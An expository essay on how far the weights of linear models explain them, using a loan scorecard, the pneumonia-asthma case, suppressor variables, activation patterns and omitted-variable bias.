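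Small departures from a single linear model can also remove its advantage. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) proved that the questions become intractable once two linear models vote on the output, but remain tractable for a small number of voting trees. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studied models that add up a curve for each feature instead of a straight line. Smallest sufficient reasons are easy to compute if the curves are smooth, but hard if each curve is a neural network, unless every feature takes only a few fixed values.

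*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) showed that a computer can quickly find a set of features that usually determines a neural network's output, averaged over a fixed dataset, with every feature in the set needed. The same task for a single input is NP-hard. Koriche and colleagues (2026) proved that finding the best linear explanation of one output of a neural network, with a limit on the number of features, is harder still. They then replaced this problem with a simpler one that can be estimated from sampled inputs, and on small and medium datasets their program found a provably best answer to the simpler problem within seconds.

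## How weights make a linear model inspectable

Räz lists four properties that make linear models easy to grasp: they have a simple geometric shape, their weights translate directly into behaviour, their features add up without interacting, and a given change in a feature has the same effect everywhere.

### The four properties in the loan model

A linear model with one feature is a straight line. With two features it is a flat sheet, tilted above a map whose coordinates are the features. The flatness also makes the border between approval and refusal straight. Because the lender's cut-off equals the constant, an applicant passes if 1.5 × income is at least 2 × debt + 40 × late payments. Rearranging gives a limit on debt:

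debt ≤ 0.75 × income − 20 × late payments

On a chart of debt against income, this limit is a straight line, and each late payment lowers it by $20,000. The refused applicant, who earns $50,000 and has paid late once, owes $20,000, but her limit is $17,500. Räz gives little weight to pictures like this, because nobody can fully draw a model with many features, and he finds it implausible that this makes such a model impossible to understand.

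In a linear credit-scoring model, each weight directly gives the effect of its feature. If debt is measured in thousands of dollars and has a weight of −2, another $1,000 of debt lowers the score by 2 points. Because the model is additive, a late payment lowers the score by 40 points whether the applicant earns $20,000 or $200,000. A loan officer can therefore work out each feature's contribution separately and add them up.

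Only linear models guarantee that the same change in an input has the same effect on the score everywhere. In the lender's model, another $1,000 of debt lowers every applicant's score by two points. If the lender replaced −2 × debt with a penalty that begins at $30,000, the score would still be a sum of separate parts, but another $1,000 of debt would lower some applicants' scores and not others'. Because the effects in a linear model are constant, a person who has seen how the score responds to small changes at one point knows how it responds at every other point. This is why an outsider needed only four invented applications to recover the secret scorecard's weights. A decision tree doesn't allow this inference, because the prediction in one leaf is no evidence about the prediction in the next.

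All this concerns what the model does with debt. Whether debt makes people default is a separate question, which the weights cannot settle.

### One refusal, two baselines

A feature's contribution is the number of points it adds to or takes from a score, compared with some baseline. The earlier calculation used zero as the baseline for every feature. The lender could instead use the average applicant as the baseline, who might earn $60,000, owe $15,000, have 0.5 late payments and score 640. Each contribution is then the weight times the difference from the average. For income, this is 1.5 × (50 − 60) = −15.

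| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Late payments | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every feature | 600 | +75 | −40 | −40 | 595 |
| Average applicant | 640 | −15 | −10 | −20 | 595 |

Both rows add up exactly, as they would for any baseline, because the difference between two weighted sums is the sum of the weighted differences. But the reasons for the refusal depend on the baseline. Measured against zero, debt and the late payment tie as the main reason, and income counts strongly in the applicant's favour. Measured against the average, the late payment is the main reason and income is the second.

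Both rows are correct. One compares her with an imaginary person who has no income, no debt and no late payments, and the other with a typical applicant. The second comparison is usually more useful, since few people apply for a loan with no income. Zero can also be arbitrary. In a medical model, body temperature's contribution relative to zero would depend on whether the hospital used Celsius or Fahrenheit. So a lender who names "the main reason" has chosen a baseline, perhaps without noticing.

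Contributions are still a better guide than weights alone. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) disputes several common arguments that linear models are interpretable, including the claim that features with larger weights have more effect. If the lender recorded income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, its weight would shrink from 1.5 to 0.0015, but its contribution measured against zero would still be 75 points.

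### Log-odds

Many linear models predict a yes or a no, and their weights take one more step to interpret. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance of repayment means odds of 3 to 1. In logistic regression, the weighted sum z is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so if a feature with a weight of 0.7 rises by one, the odds are multiplied by e^0.7 ≈ 2.01, which roughly doubles them.

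Doubling the odds does very different things to different probabilities:

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.041 | 3.9% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.01 | 67% |
| 90% | 9 | 18.1 | 94.8% |

All four of Räz's properties hold for the log-odds. For the probability, the weight still gives the direction of the effect, but the size depends on the applicant's starting probability. The secret scorecard's weight of −0.8 on late payments cuts anyone's odds of repayment by 55%. This lowers the refused applicant's probability of repayment from 87% to 75%, but it would lower a probability of 99% only to 97.8%.

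### Points and reason codes

Credit scorecards avoid this difficulty by staying on the log-odds scale and rescaling it to give convenient numbers. Multiplying z by 50 and adding 540 converts the secret scorecard back into the original loan model. On this scale, 540 points mean even odds, and the odds of repayment double about every 35 points, because 50 times the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) is about 35. Another lender could use a different multiplier and make the same decisions, as long as it adjusted the cut-off to match.

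Lenders also tend to group a feature's values into ranges and assign each range a number of points. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression on grouped values of features such as the number of late payments and the average age of a person's accounts, and cites interpretability as a reason for this choice.

Suppose the lender rebuilds its model this way. Everyone starts with 420 points, and the refused applicant earns 90 for her income range, 40 for her debt range and 40 for one late payment. Her total is 590, ten short of the cut-off. American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons, so the software ranks the features by how many points she lost on each. It then prints the codes for the largest losses, each of which stands for a fixed sentence such as "recent late payments". But "lost" again needs a baseline:

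| Feature | Her points | Highest possible | Average applicant | Lost against highest | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90 | 150 | 105 | 60 | 15 |
| Debt | 40 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Late payments | 40 | 80 | 65 | 40 | 25 |

The software lists income as her first reason if it compares her points with the highest possible, and late payments if it compares them with the average applicant's. Both calculations are exact. An applicant who wants to know what to do next may instead need to know which change would be enough and within her power.

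When people can see the reasons for their credit scores, they can also learn how to raise those scores without becoming better borrowers. Lipton gives the example of the debt ratio, which a person can improve by asking for higher credit limits and keeping their spending the same.

### Checking, editing and proving

A developer with the formula can start by comparing the signs of the weights with what people in the field know. This takes seconds and requires no test cases. Income should raise the score, and debt and late payments should lower it. If training gave debt a positive weight, the developer would look for a mistake in the data or for another feature that overlaps with debt.

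The developer can also work out what would reverse a decision. In the original model, the applicant is five points short, so she would pass with $2,500 less debt or about $3,334 more income. She would also pass if she paid off $1,000 of debt, gaining two points, and earned $2,000 more, gaining the other three.

Editing is just as predictable. If the lender halves the penalty for late payments, applicants gain 20 points for each late payment, and those with none keep the same score. The effect of deleting the term depends on how the formula is written. Deleting it from the current formula treats everyone as having no late payments, and the refused applicant's score rises to 635. If the lender first rewrites the formula around the average applicant, deletion treats everyone as having 0.5 late payments, and her score rises only to 615. The second method keeps the average score at 640, so the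 cut-off means roughly what it did before.

Training also has a single best answer, provided that no feature can be computed from the others by a weighted sum plus a constant across the training examples. To prove this, suppose two different sets of weights both had the lowest possible mean squared error. The average of the two sets gives predictions halfway between theirs, and wherever theirs differ, the halfway prediction has a smaller squared error than the two have on average. For example, if the target is 10 and the predictions are 8 and 14, the squared errors are 4 and 16, with an average of 10, while the halfway prediction of 11 has a squared error of 1. If the two sets disagreed on any training example, the averaged weights would therefore have a lower error than the lowest possible, which is a contradiction. So the two sets must agree on every training example, and different weights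 can do that only if some feature can be computed from the others in this way. That is always the case when there are fewer training examples than numbers to set, so training then has no single best answer.

Logistic regression also requires that the features not separate the two outcomes perfectly in the training data. If everyone with a late payment had defaulted and everyone else had repaid, a larger weight on late payments would always fit better, and training would never settle. Such perfect splits are likely when there are few examples and many features. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that a logistic regression drawing on up to 196 variables failed to settle acceptably with 100 or 200 training cases, and perfect splits may be the reason.

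Finally, the developer can attach a standard error to each weight, which estimates how much the weight would vary if someone retrained the model on new samples of the same size. For the seven cars, the slope is −4.57 and its standard error is 0.86. If the true relationship is a straight line and the errors are independent, bell-shaped and equally spread, a 95% interval for the slope runs from about −6.8 to −2.4. Seven cars are enough to establish that heavier cars go less far on a gallon, but not to estimate precisely how much less. The 20 cars in Google's exercise gave −0.797, well outside this range, which suggests that they were a different mix of cars. The standard error doesn't account for such a difference because it covers only chance variation between samples from the same population.

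### The pneumonia models

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described the ideal model as one that used a few key facts about the patient and was simple enough for a physician to calculate on paper.

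*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models, including a logistic regression, a set of rules and a neural network. The researchers used records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died, and kept 4,352 of the records for testing. They selected the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many of them had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, whichever model they used. For every share they examined, from 10% to 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

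The models differed much more in size. One needed only ten parameters, while the neural network had about 600. The paper described the network's black-box nature as a weakness, because it was hard to inspect what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the data.

Later accounts measure accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients and by 0.86 to 0.77 on a second dataset. The larger gap is a poor measure of how much accuracy developers lose by choosing a readable model. It comes from the 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues, which predicted severe complications and intensive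 care as well as death. Their logistic regression scored 0.829 with 800 training cases but only 0.774 with all 1,601, and they suspected that their method of choosing variables was the reason. In the same study, a set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's 0.863.

The project's real difficulty did not show up in any of these numbers. One night, as Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls, the rule-learning program produced a surprising rule: a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought that the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer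 of them died than of other patients. (Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions the rule, so the story rests on what Caruana and his co-authors wrote later.)

A model with this pattern would rate asthmatic patients as low risk, and a hospital that followed it might send them home without the care that had kept earlier asthmatic patients alive. Testing could not expose the danger, because the patients in the test set had received the same care. The plan depended on the assumption, stated by Cooper and colleagues (1997), that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption probably fails for asthmatic patients.

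The logistic regression had the same fault. Training had given asthma a negative weight, but the team could see it and change it to zero or to a positive number. They could have repaired the neural network too, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients. But according to Caruana and colleagues, they worried that the network might contain other such patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The team therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) used the same 14,199 patients to derive a rule, based on a logistic regression, that sorts patients into five classes.

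The worry was reasonable. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the old data, it predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason as with asthma. Caruana believes that the neural network had also learned such patterns. But nobody had noticed them from the project's readable models either, although chest pain and lung disease were among the 46 variables from the start. Readable weights help only if someone with enough medical knowledge to recognize an odd one examines them.

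The asthma weight is acceptable for some purposes. In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get. The model needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment, and nothing in the formula shows which use someone has in mind.

### Curves instead of weights

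The newer model in the pneumonia study was a generalized additive model, or GAM, the nearest extension of a linear model. It replaces each weight with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(late payments)

Here f₂ might stay flat up to a debt of $30,000 and then fall steeply. The model is still additive in Räz's sense, but a feature's effect is no longer constant. People can't summarise the feature in one number, but they can plot its curve and read off its contribution for any applicant. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) gives a single definition for the yes-or-no versions, in which logistic regression is the case where every curve is a straight line. A scorecard with grouped values is a case where every curve is a staircase. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes the match between GAMs and the scorecards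 used in credit.

One way to train a GAM is backfitting, which fits the income curve while holding the other curves fixed, then fits the debt curve using the new income curve, and continues cycling through the curves until they stop changing. Billa and colleagues describe a newer method, IGANN, that starts with straight lines and bends them only where a straight line fits the data poorly.

In the pneumonia model, the curve for age is flat up to 50, at about 0.25 log-odds below average. It crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A single weight for age would change the log-odds by the same amount for each year from 20 to 30 as from 70 to 80. The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86, which Caruana and colleagues could see and try to explain. They suggest that the first may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, but they can't rule out chance or the influence of other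 variables.

Curves are ambiguous in a way that a linear model's weights are not. If someone raises the whole income curve by ten points and lowers the whole debt curve by ten, every score stays the same but the contributions change. Caruana and colleagues prevent this by shifting each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, which also lets them delete a curve without changing the average score. Other ambiguities are harder to remove, especially when features overlap. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe several kinds in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* and urge caution in calling these models interpretable.

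A large model is easier to inspect one case at a time. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could study all the curves, but a doctor can sort one patient's contributions and start with the largest. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, mostly for cancer and its treatment. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of returning by about 4.7.

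Additive models can be too restrictive because a sum of separate curves cannot make the penalty for debt depend on income, as the loan network's neuron does. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features and plotted them as heat maps. In one of these, the added risk from cancer is highest for the youngest adults, while for patients without cancer risk rises with age. On the pneumonia test patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, the model with only single-feature curves 0.854, and the model with the ten pairs 0.858.

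## What a linear model's weights do not tell

The weights in the loan formula show how it computes a score, but people often infer more from them. Even if the model predicts well, a feature with a large weight may be unimportant, one with a non-zero weight may be unrelated to repayment, and one with a negative weight may not make people default.

### Size and scale

The loan model's weights are 1.5 points per thousand dollars of income and −40 points per late payment. The second is about 27 times as large in magnitude, but that ratio depends on the units the lender uses, so it does not show that late payments are 27 times as important.

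The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. The result is the number of points by which a typical difference in that feature moves the score:

| Feature | Weight | Standard deviation | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 | 30 thousand dollars | 45 |
| Debt | −2 | 15 thousand dollars | −30 |
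| Late payments | −40 | 1 | −40 |

By this measure, income matters slightly more than late payments. The ranking depends on who applies, though not on the units. If the lender moved to a town where incomes had a standard deviation of only 10, income would fall to 15 points and rank last under the same formula. A typical difference may also describe few actual people. If most applicants have no late payments and a few have five, late payments make no difference among most applicants and lower the others' scores by 200 points.

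*Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* raises a different objection, that a weighted sum of unlike quantities has no physical meaning, much as three apples and four oranges do not make seven apples. Its example is a cancer model with a weight of 0.3 on a tumour's size in square millimetres, 0.4 on its shape and 0.5 on its percentage growth. The objection is too strong, because weights can convert different quantities into a common unit. A weight of 1.5 points per thousand dollars turns an income into points that can be added to other points, just as prices turn apples and oranges into a bill. The objection has more force as a demand for reasons for the weights. A patient may fairly ask why one square millimetre of tumour should count for three-fifths as much as one percentage point of growth, and the formula does not explain why.

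### Suppressor variables

Even a weight that is large on any scale may belong to a feature that is unrelated to the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a minimal example. One sensor picks up a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

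x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The target is s, and the linear model x₁ − x₂ recovers it exactly. For instance, if s is 1 and d is 4, the sensors read 5 and 4, and the difference is 1. The second sensor's weight is −1, the same magnitude as the first sensor's. Yet the heartbeat is independent of the brain signal, so predicting s from x₂ alone would be no better than guessing. A feature like x₂, which is unrelated to the target but has a weight because it cancels noise in another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

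Suppressors also occur outside brain research. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model has to correct for age to tell whether a patient's pressure is unusual. Suppose that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age. The model would then be

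score = pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

A pressure of 135 is normal at age 70, so a 70-year-old patient with that pressure scores 0, while a 20-year-old with the same pressure scores 25. The disease in this example is equally common at every age, but a doctor who sees the negative weight on age might conclude that it is rarer among older people.

### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues (2013) propose a way to tell the two kinds of feature apart. A linear model computes its output from the features. They reverse the direction and ask how strongly the output shows up in each feature. Apart from a constant, one can write any feature as

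xⱼ = aⱼ × output + remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the output. To find aⱼ, take the covariance of both sides with the output. (The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their own averages. It is positive if they tend to rise together and zero if they have no linear relationship.) The remainder drops out, and the covariance of the output with itself is its variance, so

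aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, output) / Var(output)

The list of these numbers is the model's activation pattern. In the example the output is s. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, then

Cov(x₁, output) = Cov(s, s) + Cov(d, s) = 1 + 0 = 1

Cov(x₂, output) = Cov(d, s) = 0

The weights are [1, −1], but the activation pattern is [1, 0], which correctly shows that only the first sensor carries the signal. If the features were uncorrelated, each entry aⱼ of the pattern would have the same sign as its weight and would be zero whenever the weight was. The second sensor has a nonzero weight but a zero in the pattern because the features are correlated, as they nearly always are in brain recordings.

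In another of their examples, the unrelated channel has twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the target, and the best combination of the two reaches 0.92. Part of the two-to-one ratio comes from scale, because the unrelated channel varies much less. When each weight is multiplied by its channel's standard deviation, the unrelated channel's weight is less than half the other's.

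Even after standardising, a suppressor can have the largest weight. Suppose two sensors each record the signal s plus d plus an error, and a third records only d, where s, d and the two errors are independent and each have a variance of 1. The best weights for estimating s are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. The sensors' standard deviations are 1.73, 1.73 and 1, so the standardised weights are 0.58, 0.58 and −0.67, and the third sensor has the largest weight in absolute value even though it does not record the signal.

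### How often the weights mislead

Haufe and colleagues also tested weights on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They placed 64 channels on an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in the two left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the two upper corners, so only the disturbance reached the upper right. Random noise affected every channel. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, trained logistic regressions to tell two conditions apart, and compared the results with the true location of the signal:

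| Quantity | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three sets of weights were large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were stable from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test. A small standard error therefore doesn't rule out a suppressor. The lasso can keep a suppressor too, since it keeps any feature that improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

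Real recordings gave similar results. The researchers recorded a man's brain waves through 59 electrodes while he sat in a parked car with his eyes closed, and extracted five rhythms. A single source in the brain could account for each activation pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the best correlation for the weights was 0.56.

The disturbance in the simulation was strong by design, so the result does not show how often weights mislead on ordinary data. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, used five minutes of resting activity recorded by 38 usable electrodes inside one epilepsy patient's skull. They randomly labelled short stretches A or B and added an artificial signal to the A stretches at some of the electrodes, varying its strength and the number of electrodes. Then they trained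 two kinds of linear classifier. Electrodes without the signal rarely ranked among the ten with the highest weights, and these false positives disappeared when the signal was strong. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, although many researchers treat that method as the standard of truth.

So weights are sometimes a fair guide to where a signal is. But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concede that it is hard to know whether a given dataset is one of the favourable cases, and their data came from one patient. A strong signal isn't a guarantee in general. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the exact weights for a problem with two features. The first is the target plus noise, the second is only noise, and the two noises have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of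 c. The best linear model has

w₂ / w₁ = −c × σ₁ / σ₂

This ratio does not depend on the strength of the signal. In one of their cases, where the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and c is 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's.

### Tests of explanation methods

Many methods for explaining black boxes give each feature an importance score. On a linear model, several of them return the weights or something close to them, so they have the same problem. Wilming and colleagues derived what a range of these methods give for the two-feature problem. LIME, which fits a linear model near one case, assigns importance to the suppressor. So does SHAP, which divides the difference between an output and the average output among the features. For a linear model, the usual version of SHAP gives exactly the contributions measured against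 the average applicant, so a lender's reason codes can also include a suppressor.

The activation pattern and a few other methods give the suppressor a value of zero. One of these other methods plots, for each value of a feature, the model's average output among the cases with that value. The methods that give the suppressor zero all use the correlations in the training data, while most of the others use only the model.

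In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on 100 sets of 1,000 artificial 8-by-8-pixel images, with the signal and disturbance in the same corners as before. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random signal pixel above a random pixel without signal. Even at the highest signal strength, when the classifiers were almost always right, LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6, barely better than guessing. SHAP did moderately well, and activation patterns scored almost perfectly.

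The original activation pattern works only for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method starts with a linear model fitted near one case, as in LIME, and uses training examples near that case to convert the model's weights into an activation pattern.

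Their toy problem has three features: s₁ + d, s₂ − d, and d alone, where d is a disturbance. The target depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. Near s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the local weights have the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, so d gets as much weight as the first feature. But the covariance of d with the local model's output is proportional to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so PatternLocal gives d no importance.

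Gjølbye and colleagues then compared eleven methods on neural networks that classified images of simple shapes, using sets of 40,000 images. PatternLocal clearly did best on two of the harder tasks. When the shapes varied in position and rotation and the noise was correlated, it still beat the other explanation methods, but two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. Those filters don't use the model, and they probably succeeded because the shapes had sharp outlines. They failed on brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges.

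PatternLocal needs enough training examples near each case, and the examples must be aligned with one another, so it suits medical scans but not holiday photographs. The researchers also tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which made the comparison fair, but people working with real data don't have those answers.

In all these tests, a feature can be important only if it is statistically related to the target, so any credit given to a suppressor counts as an error. But the model does depend on its suppressor. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows. In the two-feature case with a ratio of −1.01, shuffling the suppressor raises the mean squared error by 0.51, compared with 1.91 for the informative feature. The 0.51 correctly measures how much worse the model would perform without a working second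 sensor. The error would be to conclude from it that the second sensor picks up the brain signal.

### Equally good models

A weight can also be one of many that would have served equally well. Suppose another lender records income twice, once from payslips and once from bank deposits, and the two usually differ by only about $100. Here are three models with different weights on the two features, and the points each gives for income:

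| Payslips and deposits, in thousands | Weights (3, 0) | Weights (1.5, 1.5) | Weights (10, −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 50.1 and 50 | 150.3 | 150.15 | 151 |
| 50 and 40 | 150 | 135 | 220 |

For a typical applicant, the three models' predictions differ by no more than about a point. Yet someone reading the weights would conclude that bank deposits don't matter in the first model, matter as much as payslips in the second, and count against the applicant in the third.

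Training still has a single best answer here because the two features aren't exact copies, but other pairs of weights fit almost as well. If (3, 0) is the best pair, adding t to the first weight and subtracting t from the second raises the mean squared error by t² times the average squared difference between the features. That average is 0.01, so for (10, −7), where t is 7, the increase is 0.49. If the best model has an error of 100, the error rises by about half a percent, and a slightly different sample of borrowers could easily have made (10, −7) the better fit.

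The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for all models of a given form whose error is within some tolerance of the best. If the lender accepts an error up to 1% above the best, t can range from −10 to 10, so the weight on payslips can range from −7 to 13. But the sum of the two weights must stay between about 2.97 and 3.03 if income has a standard deviation of 30. The lender can therefore trust that another $1,000 in both records adds about three points, but can't trust any statement about one record alone.

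Unlike suppressors, overlapping features show up in the standard errors. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each weight is about seven times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A penalty makes the weights look more settled by choosing among the candidate models. The lasso penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 3, 3 and 17 for the three models, so it rules out the last but does not separate the first two. A penalty on squared weights gives 9, 4.5 and 149, so it favours the even split. Both results come from the penalty, not from evidence about the two records. *Visual Knowledge Discovery* warns that a penalty may drop a cause and keep one of its consequences.

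The same overlap can make something important seem unimportant. Epidemiologists often measure people's social position by income, education and occupation, and put all three into one model. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* points out that each weight then measures only what its feature adds to the other two. No weight measures what the three have in common, which may be the core of social position. A reader who sees three small weights and concludes that social position hardly affects health has left out this common part. Adding up the effects of changing all three features together would include it.

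### A weight is not an effect

The most tempting conclusion from a weight is that changing the feature would change the target. The following numbers, which are invented, show how badly this can fail. They cover 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people during a flu season:

| Group | Vaccinated | Flu cases | Unvaccinated | Flu cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
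| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 24 (3%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 54 (5.4%) |

Vaccinated people have a lower risk in both age groups but a higher risk overall, because most of them are old. A linear model that has only vaccination as a feature, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, gives a person's risk in percentage points as

risk = 5.4 + 3 × vaccinated

If the developer adds age, coded as 1 for old and 0 for young, training gives

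risk = 3.4 − 3 × vaccinated + 10 × old

The new weight on vaccination is the average of the differences in the two groups, −5 and −1, so its sign has changed even though nobody corrected any data.

Old people make up 80% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated, a difference of 0.6. When age is left out of the model, the vaccination weight therefore also includes 0.6 of the age weight, and becomes −3 + 10 × 0.6 = +3. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The asthma weight in the pneumonia models probably arose in the same way, with intensive care as the missing feature.

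Both models are sound as predictors. A clinic that knew only who had been vaccinated should expect more flu among them. But the +3 doesn't show that the vaccine causes flu. The −3 is a better estimate of the vaccine's effect, but only if vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age are otherwise alike. If vaccinated people also wash their hands more, part of the −3 is due to handwashing.

### The Table 2 fallacy

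Once age is in the model, its weight of ten points compares old and young people with the same vaccination status, so it isn't the full effect of being old. It leaves out the indirect benefit old people get from being vaccinated more often. They are 60 percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, and vaccination lowers the risk by three points, which narrows the gap between old and young by 1.8 points. The actual gap is therefore 8.2 points, since 11% of the old people caught flu and 2.8% of the young.

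*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* credits Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland with popularising the name "Table 2 fallacy" for this mistake in 2013. Medical papers often print all of a model's weights in their second table, so readers may treat each weight as the effect of its feature. But the features may play different roles. Age is a confounder of the vaccine's effect because it influences both vaccination and flu, so a model estimating that effect should include it. Vaccination is a mediator of age's effect, a step on the way from age to flu, so including it hides part of that effect. A third kind of feature, a collider, is influenced by two other quantities, and including it can make them seem related when they are not. The first brain sensor is a collider because the signal s and the heartbeat d both affect it. If the sensor reads 5, a heartbeat of 4 implies a signal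 of 1, although the heartbeat alone implies nothing about the signal.

No choice of features suits every question. A researcher estimating the vaccine's effect should include age, but one estimating the full effect of age should leave out vaccination. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to regression for prediction and intervention, notes that estimating the effect of a different feature generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, says that a study of one treatment's effect need not report the other weights, because they are not worth reporting. That advice is sensible for such a study, but a lender could hardly follow it, because an applicant needs every weight to check her score.

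The activation pattern can also mislead about causes. Suppose that 65% of the old and 35% of the young get vaccinated, while the risks in the four groups stay the same. Then 7.2% of vaccinated people catch flu, the same share as among unvaccinated people. Vaccination has no overall relationship with flu, so its entry in the activation pattern is zero. In a model that includes age, vaccination's weight is still −3. If the vaccine works, that weight describes its effect better than the zero does.

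*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* analyses another case, a classic example from the statistician Edward Simpson in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients die. Treatment has no relationship with death until sex is added to the model, which gives treatment a non-zero weight. Treatment is therefore a suppressor, like the heartbeat sensor. Haufe and colleagues (2026) write that suppressors have no causal association with the target, which is true of the heartbeat but need not be true of a treatment. The weights and correlations alone cannot show whether a feature resembles the heartbeat or the treatment.

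### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Defenders of linear models can reasonably reply to all these examples that the weights describe the function exactly. Räz distinguishes understanding of a model, which means grasping how its output depends on its inputs, from understanding with a model, which means using it to grasp something about the world. Räz accepts Lipton's complaint that weights are fragile, but treats it as a problem for understanding with a model.

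The weights still describe a linear model's function correctly when there are suppressors, overlapping features or omitted variables. The model x₁ − x₂ subtracts the second sensor's reading. The model with weights of 10 and −7 takes points away for bank deposits, so an applicant with $50,000 on her payslips and $40,000 in deposits would lose points for the deposits. The activation pattern describes the function less well than the weights do. Anyone who took [1, 0] as a guide to the output would expect it to ignore the second sensor, but raising that input by one lowers the output by one. Haufe and colleagues (2013) also note that when a linear model is trained by least squares, which minimizes the mean squared error, each feature has the same covariance with the output as with the target. A researcher could therefore get the pattern, up to a common factor, from the data without training a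 model.

The weights describe only how the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed, as when a technician edits the second sensor's reading. If the patient's heart beats harder, both readings rise together and the output stays the same. To predict how the model will respond to such events, a developer also has to know how the features move together.

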